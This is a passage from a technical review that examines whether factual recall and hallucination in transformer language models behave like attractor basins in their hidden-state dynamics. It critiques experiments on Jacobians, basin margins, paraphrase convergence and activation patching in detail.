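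The measurement covers only the most stretched direction, which can involve any of the 16 tokens and may have little to do with the answer. Thousands of other directions could contract at the same time. Farid lists finding how many directions expand as an open problem.

### Where the stretching comes from

Jaca and colleagues measured separately how attention and the MLP change a disturbance in each layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In every layer, both can stretch a disturbance in some directions. In all but the first few layers, the MLP also stretches disturbances on average across directions. Results were similar in Phi-4-mini.

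The disturbance in the residual stream need not grow by the same factor, because the MLP receives a normalised copy of the state and adds its output to the original. If normalisation divides a disturbance of length 1 by 10 and the MLP doubles the result, the MLP adds a vector of length 0.2 to the original disturbance. The new length is 1.2 if this vector points the same way and 0.8 if it points the opposite way. A part of the network that stretches its own input can therefore shrink differences in the residual stream.

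Jaca and colleagues followed a small but finite disturbance through the whole network. It grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last ones. They think the model's prediction becomes fixed in those last layers. That would be contraction toward an output, and it could also happen when the output is wrong.

### From mid-depth to the output

Ostrow and colleagues measured longer spans of layers in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. Their paper explains the Jacobian lens, a tool that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026 to translate hidden states into words. The lens averages Jacobians from an intermediate layer at one token to the final layer at later tokens.

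The 768 individual Jacobians computed for each model run from the middle layer at one token to the last layer at the next. The 96 texts included Wikipedia articles in six languages, computer code, poems and recipes. The Jacobians' singular values fall off roughly as a power law, so a few directions have much more influence than the rest, with no clear cut-off between them.

According to their theory, the lens favours directions in which a disturbance has a large effect on the output that stays similar over many later tokens and across different texts. In all four models, the directions it picked were more consistent across tokens and texts than random ones, so some differences between hidden states evidently reach the output reliably. In Qwen3-14B, the effect fell off more steeply from one direction to the next, which Ostrow and colleagues take as a hint that larger models are more stable.

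These Jacobians are relevant to recall because information about France has to travel from "France" to "is". But they cannot show whether the state at either token recovers from a disturbance. A small singular value means that little of the disturbance reached the next token, but all of it could remain at the original one. The researchers also compared only the 100 largest singular values of each Jacobian, whereas contraction would be easiest to see in the smallest.

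### What mixed stretching and shrinking implies

These measurements suggest that the layers shrink differences between states in some directions and stretch them in others, without collapsing all states to a single point. This rules out the layers pulling every state toward a common centre, but separate facts could still have separate attractors. The map (3x − x³)/2, for example, stretches small differences near 0, the boundary between its two basins, and shrinks them near its attractors at 1 and −1. A positive exponent at an arbitrary place in a Wikipedia article could similarly come from a state near a boundary. Testing whether recalled facts are attractors therefore requires measuring exponents at states where the model has just recalled a fact. If even a tiny push from "Paris" toward "Tokyo" grew there, the state would not be a point attractor, even if the layers strongly shrank differences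 in wording.

*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) gives another reason to doubt separate attractors, though a weak one. Kayal and Dashti fitted one linear map to the layer-to-layer changes in Qwen2.5-3B for each of 57 school and university subjects. These maps explained about 99% of the variance in the next state in most of the middle layers.

A linear map cannot have two separate attractors. If it leaves two states unchanged, it also leaves every state on the line between them unchanged, so a small shift along that line would persist. If the middle layers applied one linear map, they could not have a separate attractor for each fact.

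But much of the good fit comes from the similarity between neighbouring layers' states. On five of the subjects, predicting no change gave an average error of 24.5% over all layers, compared with 19% for the linear map. The differences between facts could easily be in that 19%.

### The missing comparison

None of these papers compares facts a model can recall with facts it can't. Most used general text, and their averages mix states that led to good predictions with states that led to guesses. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) define a basin as a set of states with the same output, and say that this is not an attractor basin in the strict sense. Such a basin can exist without any contraction, as in the toy MLP.

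To make the comparison, researchers could start with questions about one relation, such as capitals, and use several wordings of each question to find out which answers the model reliably knows. For every prompt, they would compute how the later layers change small disturbances in three kinds of direction:

- from one wording of a question toward another wording of the same question
- from one fact toward another, such as from France's capital toward Japan's
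- random directions, as a baseline

This does not require the full Jacobian, because software can directly calculate the Jacobian's effect on a chosen direction, as Farid did to estimate his exponents. The researchers should keep the results for individual prompts instead of averaging the Jacobians. They should also repeat the calculation with the attention outputs held fixed, in case attention restores the answer from the prompt.

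Suppose the states for two wordings of the question about France are 1 unit apart at an early layer and 0.5 apart at a late one, while the states for France and Japan are 4 units apart and then 8. The distance between wordings falls from a quarter of the distance between countries to a sixteenth. Growth in the size of the states barely affects this ratio. But the ratio would also fall if the layers only pushed the two countries apart, so the separate distances are needed too.

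If each known fact had an attractor, the layers would shrink the differences between states caused by wording, or by small pushes toward other facts, more strongly for known facts than for unknown ones. A fair comparison would need known and unknown questions with similar output entropy and similarly common subject names, because the contraction might otherwise reflect the model's confidence or its familiarity with a name. If the states for different wordings converged just as strongly when the model did not know the answer, the contraction would be part of how it processes language in general and would not show whether it had recalled a fact.

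## Whether individual facts have their own basins

Liang and colleagues compared facts a language model knows with facts it doesn't. They taught the model invented facts, so they knew exactly which ones it had learned, and measured how far its hidden states were from the states for those facts. They then repeated the measurement with ordinary facts such as national capitals. In both tests, the distance separated correct answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. This is the most direct evidence so far that each fact has its own attractor, but the distance doesn't show whether nearby states move toward the state for a fact, as they would if it were an attractor.

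### Teaching a model 1,600 codes

The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. The facts paired 1,600 invented entities, named E000000 to E001599, with random five-digit codes. The team left the model's original weights unchanged and trained LoRA adapters, small matrices added to chosen weight matrices. One adapter changed the queries and keys, which determine which positions attention draws from. Another changed the values, which determine what information attention copies. A third changed the MLPs, and a fourth changed all of these.

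The team also varied the wording of the prompts. In single-template training, every prompt had the form "Q: What is E000000's code? A:". Multi-template training used 53 forms, including "Tell me E000000's code." and some that began with a remark about the weather.

With single-template training, all four adapters learned every code but could recall it only in the wording they had trained on:

| Part changed | Training steps needed | Recall, same wording | Recall, same wording after added context | Recall, other wordings |
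|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 30,620 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Values | 17,240 | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| MLPs | 8,260 | 100% | 63% | 0% |
| All | 7,880 | 100% | 20% | 0% |

The MLPs learned much faster than the attention matrices, which fits the account of MLPs as key-value memories. Liang and colleagues conclude that the MLPs shape the basins. However, the model also memorised all 1,600 codes using the adapter for queries and keys, which changes no MLP, so a model can learn new facts without forming new basins in its MLPs.

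*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) suggests that the zeros in the last column may be due to the form of the request rather than to each fact having a very narrow basin. In its experiments, a model learned facts from declarative sentences and then failed completely when a prompt asked for them as a list. Replacing only the "context state", which carries the form of the request, with the one from the training form raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap lowered it from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the state at the entity's name had no effect.

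A single direction accounted for much of this effect. For questions about capitals, it restored 92.1% of answers when derived from facts of the same type and 91.0% when derived from other types. The wording may therefore switch retrieval on or off for many facts at once. If so, a failure to recall one code in a new wording is weak evidence about that code's basin.

### Symmetry and noise

Liang and colleagues also split each layer's Jacobian into contributions from attention and the MLP. For attention, they looked at how the last token's state affects itself:

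J = Σ aₕ Oₕ Vₕ

Here aₕ is the weight that head h gives to the token's own position, and Vₕ and Oₕ are the matrices that read from the state and write back to it. At layer 15, this sum had a symmetry score of 0.64, compared with 0.02 when every head counted equally. The difference arises because most heads put nearly all their weight on the first token of the prompt, and the few that attend to the token itself tend to have symmetric matrices (r = 0.88). Five model families showed a similar peak in the middle layers.

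Hopfield networks also have symmetric weights, and a symmetric J means the update follows the slope of an energy surface. Liang and colleagues describe these heads as contracting the hidden state toward stored patterns, but symmetry only rules out rotation, and the state can still grow. If J is symmetric with eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5, the new state h + Jh is 1.5 times as large in one direction and half as large in the other. Contraction requires all the eigenvalues to lie between −2 and 0, and a symmetry score does not measure their signs.

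They came closer to testing for an attractor by adding random noise to the input embeddings while the model wrote a code. With the multi-template MLP adapter, recall was perfect at a noise level of 0.5%, about 6% of codes were wrong at 1%, and nearly all were wrong at 2%. The single-template adapter was wrong 91% of the time at 1% noise.

The basins are wider than these percentages suggest. The team set the noise level as a share of the embedding's length but applied it to each of the embedding's 2,048 numbers separately, so the total disturbance is about √2,048, or 45, times the stated level. A level of 0.5% therefore moves an embedding by about 23% of its length, and 1% moves it by about 45%. However, the team checked only whether the code was still correct, and it can be correct even if the hidden state doesn't return to its original course.

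### Distance from the nearest known fact

For each learned entity i, the team averaged the final-layer hidden state over a few standard wordings to get a basin centre mᵢ. They measured the state at the position where the model is about to write the first digit. For a query with hidden state h(x), the margin is the distance to the nearest centre:

δ(x) = minᵢ |h(x) − mᵢ|

The gap is how much further away the second-nearest centre is:

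gap(x) = δ₂(x) − δ(x)

A query whose state is 22 units from the nearest centre and 133 from the next nearest has a margin of 22 and a gap of 111. A small margin and a large gap mean the state is close to one learned fact and far from all the others.

The main test used 450 queries and the MLP adapter with multi-template training. The table shows averages for each group:

| Query | Number | Correct | Output entropy | Margin | Gap |
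|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned entity | 200 | 100% | 0.00 | 22 | 111 |
| Learned entity, new wording | 50 | 100% | 0.00 | 35 | 97 |
| Learned entity, different code in the prompt | 50 | 32% | 0.11 | 102 | 40 |
| Unknown entity | 100 | 0% | 0.38 | 133 | 9 |
| Unknown entity, code in the prompt | 50 | 0% | 0.49 | 150 | 4 |

The margin predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.968 for output entropy. On the first and fourth groups alone, the margin reached 1.000 and entropy 0.981. A linear probe trained on the hidden states reached 0.964 in a related test.

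Liang and colleagues emphasise that to catch all 100 hallucinations about unknown entities, an entropy detector would have to reject 99.5% of the correct answers, while a detector using the margin would reject none. But the single most confident hallucination determines the entropy threshold. Entropy would do much better if a user could accept missing a few errors, as its AUROC shows. Its real weakness is that about 13% of the hallucinations had almost no entropy, and the team found that such confident errors make up a larger share of all errors in larger models.

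The second row is the best evidence in the experiment. The model had not seen these wordings in training, yet its states were much closer to a learned entity's centre than the states for unknown entities were. Training on 53 wordings evidently taught it to represent an entity similarly in new wordings.

The large margins for unknown entities are harder to interpret. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about how many training examples had a refusal as the correct response to an unknown entity, giving 1,000 in one place and none in another. If the training did include such examples, the model was trained directly to distinguish unknown entities from learned ones, and a clear separation would be unsurprising.

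### Conflicts and captured states

In the third group, the prompt supplied a code that contradicted the one the model had learned. The model's state was still closest to the correct entity's centre in 96% of cases, but the model often gave a wrong answer. The margin and other measurements at the first digit therefore predicted errors poorly, with AUROCs below 0.75.

When the code in the prompt conflicted with the learned code, the single-template adapters never gave the learned one. The query and key adapter copied the prompt's code 99.5% of the time. The MLP adapter did so 59% of the time and otherwise gave neither code, often because it miscopied only the last digit, as in 98259 for 98255. Liang and colleagues conclude that the outcome develops over several digits, which would explain why a measurement at the first digit misses it.

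The team also followed the states of 60 unknown entities and classed 31 as captured by a learned entity's basin and 29 as wandering. The captured ones had lower output entropy (0.16 compared with 0.44), so the model's output was more certain when its state approached a learned fact, even though it was the wrong one. This complicates the idea that hallucination is the absence of a basin.

At the first digit, however, only 9 of 100 unknown entities showed signs of capture. The states of those 9 were about 120 units from the nearest centre, compared with 134 for the other unknown entities and 22 for learned ones. Liang and colleagues expect this distance to shrink as the model writes more digits. It may, but each digit stays in the context and affects the next, so the states could also become similar because the digits are similar. When a made-up code matched one from training, the matching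 code did not belong to the entity with the nearest centre about 84% of the time. Most of these matches therefore come from a general bias toward trained codes rather than capture by a particular basin.

### Perfect recall without separate basins

The same paper contains strong evidence that recall doesn't need the geometry it describes. The team trained single-template adapters on different numbers of entities and measured how well the margin distinguished learned entities from unknown ones:

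| Part changed | 25 entities | 100 entities | 400 entities | 1,600 entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 0.871 | 0.422 | 0.755 | 0.602 |
| Values | 0.983 | 0.847 | 0.621 | 0.649 |
| MLPs | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.476 | 0.434 |
| All | 0.719 | 0.875 | 0.434 | 0.536 |

The AUROC is close to 0.5 for most adapters trained on 400 or more entities. Yet the adapters trained on 1,600 entities recalled every code when prompted with the training wording. A model can evidently recall a fact perfectly even when its margin is no smaller than for a fact it never learned.

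Training on multiple templates per fact raised the MLP adapter's AUROC at 1,600 entities from 0.434 to 0.993, so the variety of wordings matters more than whether the model has learned the fact. Common facts such as France's capital appear in many wordings in ordinary training data, but an obscure fact may appear in only one or two. If pretrained models behave like these adapters, the margin would be least reliable for obscure facts, where errors are most likely.

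The result also depends on the layer. The team had trained another version of the adapter alongside a network for predicting errors. In that version, the margin distinguished learned from unknown entities at close to chance level in the first layers and best at layers 28 to 30. Its AUROC then fell to 0.725 at the last layer, where the main experiment had found perfect separation. Liang and colleagues attribute the decline to the final layers converting the state into a prediction, but states that had settled into fixed points should not lose their separation a few layers later.

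### Ordinary facts and the choice of centres

The invented codes might be a special case, so the team also tested the original model without an adapter. They asked it 196 questions about national capitals, official languages and continents, and it answered 149 correctly. The average margin was 44.7 for correct answers and 87.5 for wrong ones, with no overlap, so the margin's AUROC was 1.000, compared with only 0.622 for entropy. Liang and colleagues take this as proof that pretrained models also store facts in basins.

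Each centre was the average of the states for three wordings of one question, and only the 149 questions that the model had answered correctly had centres. This difference between correct and wrong answers can produce a perfect AUROC even without any attraction.

Suppose each hidden state is the sum of two random vectors, one for the fact and one for the wording. Each of the 2,048 numbers has a variance of 1 from the fact and 0.1 from the wording. A centre is the average over three wordings of one question. If a query uses one of those wordings, its squared distance from its own centre is about

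2,048 × 0.1 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 137

so the distance is about 12. For the centre of an unrelated fact, the squared distance is about

2,048 × (1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1/3) ≈ 4,369

so the distance is about 66. The nearest of 149 unrelated centres would be slightly closer, at about 64.

| Query | Nearest centre | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, wording used for the centre | Its own | 12 |
| Correct answer, new wording | Its own | 17 |
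| Wrong answer, no centre of its own | An unrelated fact's | 64 |
| Wrong answer with its own centre, new wording | Its own | 17 |

The first and third rows correspond to the published comparison if the queries used the same wordings as the centres. The margin would separate the two cases perfectly, although nothing in this example depends on whether the model knows the fact. The distances differed by a factor of about 2 in the real experiment and 5 here, but the same calculation gives a factor of about 2 if the wording variance is raised from 0.1 to 1.6.

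A fair test would build centres for all 196 questions, including those the model got wrong, and measure the distance to each centre from a wording that was not used to build it. If wrong answers were still further from their own centres than correct ones, their states would really be less consistent across wordings. In the random example, both distances would be 17 and the AUROC would be 0.5.

A follow-up experiment in the paper comes close to showing the effect of the missing centres. The team measured the margin for questions about languages and continents using only the centres for capitals, so correct answers to these questions no longer had their own centres. The AUROC fell to 0.528 for continents and 0.171 for languages, where correct answers were usually further from the centres than wrong ones. Liang and colleagues explain that questions about languages occupy a different region from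 questions about capitals. That is reasonable, but it means that a large margin can simply indicate an unfamiliar type of question.

Pooling languages and continents gave an AUROC of 0.849, higher than for either one alone. That can happen only if the margin mainly distinguishes one type of question from the other and the model makes more mistakes on one type. The original 196 questions may have had the same problem. The follow-up's appendix lists 115 correct capitals out of 120, which would leave 42 of the 47 errors among the languages and continents. Flagging every question that isn't about a capital would then give an AUROC of about 0.83. However, other percentages in the appendix fit a more even split of errors, so the true figure could be much lower.

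The comparison with an ordinary probe is unfair for a similar reason. A logistic regression on the full hidden state reached an AUROC of 0.809, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the margin captures structure that a linear probe misses. But the margin uses a centre for each correct answer, which amounts to a list of the questions the model gets right, while the probe uses only the hidden state.

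The team also tried TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They counted 59 of the model's answers as correct by matching them with lists of reference answers, which is probably an undercount because a correct answer can be phrased in many ways. The margin reached an AUROC of 0.858 with centres for those 59 questions, compared with 0.656 for entropy. The margin's AUROC fell to 0.476, slightly worse than guessing, when they used the centres for capitals instead.

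A monitor would therefore need a centre for every fact the model might correctly recall. Otherwise, it would flag correct answers about facts that had no centre. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that computing centres at scale is an open problem.

### Whether different wordings converge

If each fact had an attractor, the states for different wordings of a question should come closer together over the layers. Research on paraphrases gives only limited support for this.

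The largest study, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026), used ordinary statements rather than questions. It compared about 2,000 sentences with their paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. One pair was "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it clearly dropped only at the last layer.

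Acevedo and colleagues show that the central layers arrange sentences by meaning, which could happen without the states for a sentence and its paraphrase moving closer together. Their measure takes each sentence's nearest neighbour among the originals and checks how near the corresponding paraphrases are to each other, then does the same in reverse. It doesn't use the distance between a sentence and its paraphrase, so the score would still be 1 if all the paraphrases were a long way from the originals but had the same neighbours.

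Vasilenko (2026), in *Identity as Attractor*, directly measured distances between internal states in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. He compared a 609-word description of an AI agent with seven paraphrases of it and with seven descriptions of other agents. Averaged over all tokens, the distance between paraphrases was 41% of the distance to the other descriptions at layer 8, 37% at layer 16 and 32% at layer 24. But when he used only the last token, which matters most for factual recall, the paraphrases were no closer to one another than to the other descriptions. However, his documents did not end with a question, so the model had no shared answer to prepare at the last token.

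Some paraphrases fail to converge. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on the same counting task in five wordings. The correct answer was 10, but the model answered 14 to one wording, 8 to two and 10 to the other two. Just before layer 26 of 28, the state favoured 10 for two of the wordings and 8 for the other three. The task involved counting rather than recall, but the result shows that different wordings of one question can still produce different states close to the output.

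*Hallucination-R1* (2026) gives three factual examples in which a model answered a question correctly but a paraphrase of it incorrectly. For both wordings, the researchers measured how strongly the state at each layer favoured the correct answer over the wrong one. The measurements for the two wordings differed little in the early and middle layers and much more in the later ones. These examples show that the layers can amplify the effect of a difference in wording. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose cases in which the answers differed.

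### States that share an answer

Even if the internal states for different wordings of a factual question did converge, the reason might be that the wordings lead to the same next word. The model rescales the final hidden state and computes every token's score from the result. Two states give identical probabilities only if their scores differ by the same amount for every token. Because there are far more tokens than dimensions, this normally requires the rescaled states to be identical. So if "The capital of France is" and "France's capital city is" lead to nearly the same predictions, their rescaled final states have to be similar, whatever happened in earlier layers.

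Sharing only the most likely token is a weaker requirement, but long training can strengthen its effect. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on 800 short sequences with eight possible labels, such as "768 dark-red small-circle", labelled "red circle". Early in training, the last-layer states also reflected similarities between labels, such as a shared colour. With much more training, especially in larger models, the states approached an arrangement that reflected only which label each sequence had. This pattern was generally strongest near the output, while earlier layers could still reflect the shared attributes.

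Neural collapse, the theory behind this result, predicts that all contexts with the same next token end up at one point. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measures how close real language models come to this by averaging the last-layer states of all contexts that precede a given token. A basin centre is almost the same average, restricted to one question. For capitals, the two averages are hard to tell apart because each country usually has a different capital.

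The confound also affects comparisons between languages. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) found that the states for English, Chinese and reordered versions of a reasoning problem became similar in the final layers. But the study included only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly, so similar states near the output were to be expected.

The invented codes partly avoid this problem. The first digit of a five-digit code has only nine possible values, so about 180 of the 1,600 entities share each one. If the next token alone determined the state, those entities would have nearly the same centre and the gaps would be close to zero. The average gap was 111, so the states contain more than the next digit, perhaps the rest of the code or the entity's name. Because every entity had only one fact, the experiment cannot show whether the clusters belong to facts or to entities.

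*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) separates facts from answers much better. Rana asked four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 2,256 questions with 62 possible answers, such as countries and sports, so many different facts had the same answer. He calculated a centre for each answer by averaging the model's states across all the questions where it gave that answer, correctly or not. He then tested these centres on questions about other subjects, which avoids the problem of missing centres in the test with capitals.

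In Llama, the nearest centre matched the model's own answer for 32% of questions at layer 14, 71% at layer 15, and up to 94% in later layers. The other models showed a similar jump. When Rana built the centres from one wording and tested them on others, the share in Llama was still 94% late in the network. So new wordings of a question end up in the same region, as long as the model gives the same answer.

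But each region corresponds to an answer rather than to an individual fact. A centre for Argentina built only from questions about people's citizenship also identified Argentina in questions about towns and films. In Llama, centres built from one type of question identified the answer in other types 91% of the time. An attractor for a single fact should distinguish a person's citizenship from the location of a town, and these centres mostly did not. They also matched the model's answer when it was wrong. Centres based on the true answers matched the true answer only 61% to 75% of the time.

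The centres strongly influence what the models write. Rana took questions the models had answered wrongly and shifted their internal states from the centre of the wrong answer to the centre of the right one. Late in the network, these shifts produced the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases, while random shifts of the same size did so in only 2% to 4%. Before the jump, shifting the states toward the right answer almost never worked.

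Removing the directions that the model uses to write the answer's name left the share in Llama at 94%, so the centres also contain more than those directions. But Rana notes that a plan to say "Argentina" could lie along other directions, and his tests cannot distinguish such a plan from knowledge of the fact.

The results also don't show that states with the same answer are drawn together. Rana measured tightness, the average squared distance between the centres and their midpoint divided by the average squared distance of the questions from their own centres. It rose 16- to 25-fold over the layers, but it can rise just because the centres move apart. Judging by the shifts he applied, the distance between two centres grew from 3–5% of a state's length early in the network to 42–49% late in it. That is at least an eightfold increase, or about 70-fold once squared.

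If those pairs of centres were typical, the distance between them grew much more than tightness did, so the questions must also have spread out around their own centres, even relative to the length of the states. The layers would then have formed the groups by pushing different answers apart, not by pulling questions with the same answer together.

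## Whether false answers have basins of their own

Rana's centres matched the models' answers even when those answers were wrong, so a false "Argentina" and a true one can end up in the same region. Researchers have proposed three explanations, in terms of attractors, for why a model reaches the wrong answer, and they are hard to reconcile.

### Absence, capture and boundaries

According to Liang and colleagues, a model hallucinates about a fact because it has no basin for that fact. But a missing basin can't be enough on its own to cause hallucination. Before the team trained any adapters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had no information about the invented entities, and it correctly declined to give codes for them. It made up codes only after the team had trained an adapter on the codes of other entities.

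Cherukuri and Varshney argue that a model hallucinates when its layers pull the hidden state into a basin where it loses the details of the question. Akarlar also attributes hallucination to capture by a basin, but over generation steps rather than layers, with one basin for true continuations of a prompt and another for false ones.

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, instead place hallucinations at the boundary between two stable regions of hidden states. A small change leaves the answer correct in the known region and leaves it as "I don't know" in the unknown region. They expect most hallucinations to occur in the unstable region between the two, where a small change can abruptly alter the answer.

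These accounts differ on what happens after a small push to the hidden state. Suppose a model is about to name Yangon, the former capital, as the capital of Myanmar. Researchers push the hidden state at the last token slightly, hold the attention outputs fixed, and track the distance between the pushed and original states through the remaining layers. They do the same for questions that the model answers correctly.

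| Account | Push to a true answer's state | Push to a false answer's state |
|---|---|---|
| Absence (Liang and colleagues) | Shrinks | Stays about the same size |
| Capture (Cherukuri and Varshney) | Shrinks less than for a false answer, or not at all | Shrinks |
| Boundary (Luan and colleagues) | Shrinks | Grows, and may change the answer |

Strictly, the absence account is only that nothing pulls the false answer's state toward a stored fact, so the push might also grow. If the push reliably shrank for false answers, that would be evidence against both the absence and boundary accounts. The main experiments on capture used other methods.

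### A theory of one region for false answers

Cherukuri and Varshney's proof that states stay trapped assumes that the layers contract. A second theorem tries to show why they would. When attention cannot tell which tokens matter, the argument goes, it spreads its weight almost evenly and stops bringing in specific information. The proof gives each layer a shrinking factor of

α = N × (1 + A + M)

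where A, M and N are the most by which attention, the MLP and normalisation can stretch a small difference between states. The 1 stands for the old state, which the residual stream carries over. The proof assumes that N is below 1, and then that a small enough basin and even enough attention will bring α below 1 as well.

This step doesn't work. Shrinking the basin helps only with higher-order terms, such as those proportional to the square of the distance, because they decrease faster than the distance itself. The terms from attention and the MLP are linear, so they stay proportional to the distance however small the basin is. With N = 0.9 and A = M = 0.2, α is 1.26, so the bound would still allow a difference to grow by 26% in one layer.

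The proof also normalises the state after adding the outputs of attention and the MLP. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models normalise only the copy of the state that goes into each component. Without that final normalisation, the estimate loses its factor of N, so α can't fall below 1. Real layers might still contract near these states, since α is only an upper limit on growth, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

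Even a valid α below 1 would not produce the complete collapse the paper describes. Because attention is only nearly even, each layer adds a small error, which the last line of the proof drops. If α is 0.9 and each layer adds an error of up to 0.1, the upper bound on the distance shrinks toward 1 rather than zero.

The paper also claims that true answers rarely enter the basin, because their average distance from its centre is large. A large average doesn't guarantee this. If 90 states lie at the centre and 10 lie 100 units away, the average distance is 10. The paper's formula would then put at most 10% of the states within 1 unit of the centre, but 90% are there.

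The theory also sets a minimum for the ratio of the variance of true states to the variance of false ones, and this minimum rises with the number of valid answers. In the smallest Llama model, the ratio was 4.55 for short questions from the HaluEval dataset, which have one right answer, but 1.45 for summaries, which have many acceptable versions. Cherukuri and Varshney attribute the lower ratio to false summaries also varying widely. That's plausible, but it means the supposed constant in the formula changes with the task, so the formula can't predict how the ratio will differ between tasks.

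### How well the false states separate

To test for basins, Cherukuri and Varshney averaged the hidden states of examples labelled true and, separately, those of examples labelled false, then scored new examples by their distances from the two averages. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer for each model and task. MuSiQue questions require combining several facts, and FEVER contains claims to verify.

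| Model | HaluEval QA | MuSiQue | FEVER | HaluEval summaries | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.670 | 0.681 | 0.741 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.702 | 0.669 | 0.771 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.728 | 0.663 | 0.738 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.727 | 0.912 | 0.515 | 0.508 | 0.607 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.571 | – | – | – | 0.944 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.704 | – | – | – | 0.939 |

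Some of these AUROCs are high, but they show only that true and false examples have different average states. The theory's reference states instead come from prompts with almost no content, such as "Hello". The false examples could still be far from those reference states, and the layers may not have pulled them toward any state.

The model may not have generated the false answers itself. *CHORD* (2026) explains that each question in HaluEval comes with a right answer and a hallucinated one, and Cherukuri and Varshney's prompt contains a question followed by an answer. They say the states come from the model's own generation, but they take the labels from the dataset. If the model only read the false answers, its states cannot show what would have led it to produce them.

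The true and false answers supplied to a model can also differ in superficial ways. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), answer length alone was a strong signal of hallucination, and false answers tended to be longer in both HaluEval and the main datasets. An equally simple difference might explain why the three perfect scores on MuSiQue came from layer 1 or layer 3, and why layer 3 was also the best for HaluEval QA in both small Llama models. Those layers are very early for a model to represent whether an answer is true. Matching the true and false answers for length would be an easy check.

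The two largest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, don't fit the theory well. Cherukuri and Varshney expect poor separation on TruthfulQA, because a model recalls a popular misconception as confidently as a fact. The four small models did score lower on TruthfulQA than on short factual questions, but the two largest showed the reverse, with about 0.94 on TruthfulQA and much weaker results on HaluEval QA. Llama's 95% interval on HaluEval QA ran from 0.503 to 0.731.

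*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) also gives little support for a pull toward one centre. The researchers conditioned models on a correct or an incorrect one-token answer. The two answers displaced the hidden state by about the same amount but in different directions, whereas a pull toward a centre would more naturally appear as a difference in distance. In this experiment, too, the researchers supplied the wrong answers.

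### Scoring states and steering the model

Cherukuri and Varshney also tried to show that the basin causes hallucinations. In one test, they moved the states of true examples step by step toward the average false state and used a classifier to estimate how likely each state was to be a hallucination. Since the classifier had learned to separate these two groups, the estimate was almost bound to rise.

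Suppose true states average 0 and false states average 4 on some scale, and the classifier gives a state x a hallucination probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2(x − 2))). Moving x from 0 to 4 raises the probability from 1.8% to 98.2%, a 55-fold increase that can be calculated without running a language model.

Their other test is a real intervention. While the model was generating text, they shifted its hidden states along the direction from the true average to the false one, so later layers and tokens could respond. For comparison, they used a random direction and one perpendicular to the basin direction. This test could have been good evidence that the direction produces false answers.

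The test used only five prompts, and according to the paper's technical notes, the hallucination probabilities again came from the classifier. A push along the direction the classifier uses can raise its score even if every answer the model writes stays true. Someone would have to grade the answers to find out whether the push made them false.

### True and false answers to the same prompt

Akarlar avoided several of these problems by comparing false answers that the model had produced itself with true answers to the same prompt. He sampled 20 continuations of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model, at a temperature of 0.7. A program labelled the continuations true, false or other by searching for key words. For 27 prompts, at least two continuations were true and at least two were false.

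Only four of the 27 were plain questions of fact, all about capitals, so most of the evidence is not about factual recall. Twelve contained a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", and eight mentioned invented things, such as the "Krasnov Effect". The other three were two sums and a common misconception.

He then used activation patching on eight of these prompts, with three trials per prompt at each layer. He tried to correct false runs by replacing the hidden state at the first generated token with the state from a true run, and to corrupt true runs by doing the reverse.

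| | Average over 28 layers | Best layer | Without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, from false to true | 16.0% | 33.3% | 10.4% |
| Corruption, from true to false | 68.5% | 87.5% | Not reported |

Akarlar concludes that the false basin is easy to enter and hard to leave. He points out that even the least effective layer corrupted answers at five times the 10.4% rate. But that rate is the share of true answers when the model attempts the same prompts again, so it is a baseline only for correction. Corruption should be compared with how often a new attempt is false.

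In his full results, 55% of the continuations across all 27 prompts were false, 32% were true and 13% were neither. The eight prompts he patched were evidently harder, since only 10.4% of new attempts at them were true. If 13% of those attempts were also neither, roughly 77% were false, more than the average corruption rate of 68.5%.

A fair baseline could be lower than 77%, because a true run has already started with a token from a true answer. Measuring it would require continuing true runs from that token without a patch, with a patch from another true run, and with a patch from an unrelated prompt. Akarlar ran such controls for correction but not for corruption, so the asymmetry could just reflect how often the model gets these prompts wrong anyway.

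The best layers may also have ranked highest by chance. With 24 trials per layer, if the true correction rate were 16% at every layer, the best layer would still reach 33.3% or more about 55% of the time. If the true corruption rate were 68.5% at every layer, the highest rate would be at least 87.5% about as often. The rates varied between layers by no more than chance would predict, so there's little sign that the layer mattered.

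The corruption rate was higher than the correction rate in all three experiments with the same token at layer 20. The corruption rate was 87.5% in the first experiment and between 58% and 67% in the other two. The correction rate was 20.8% in the first, then 29.2% and 12.5%.

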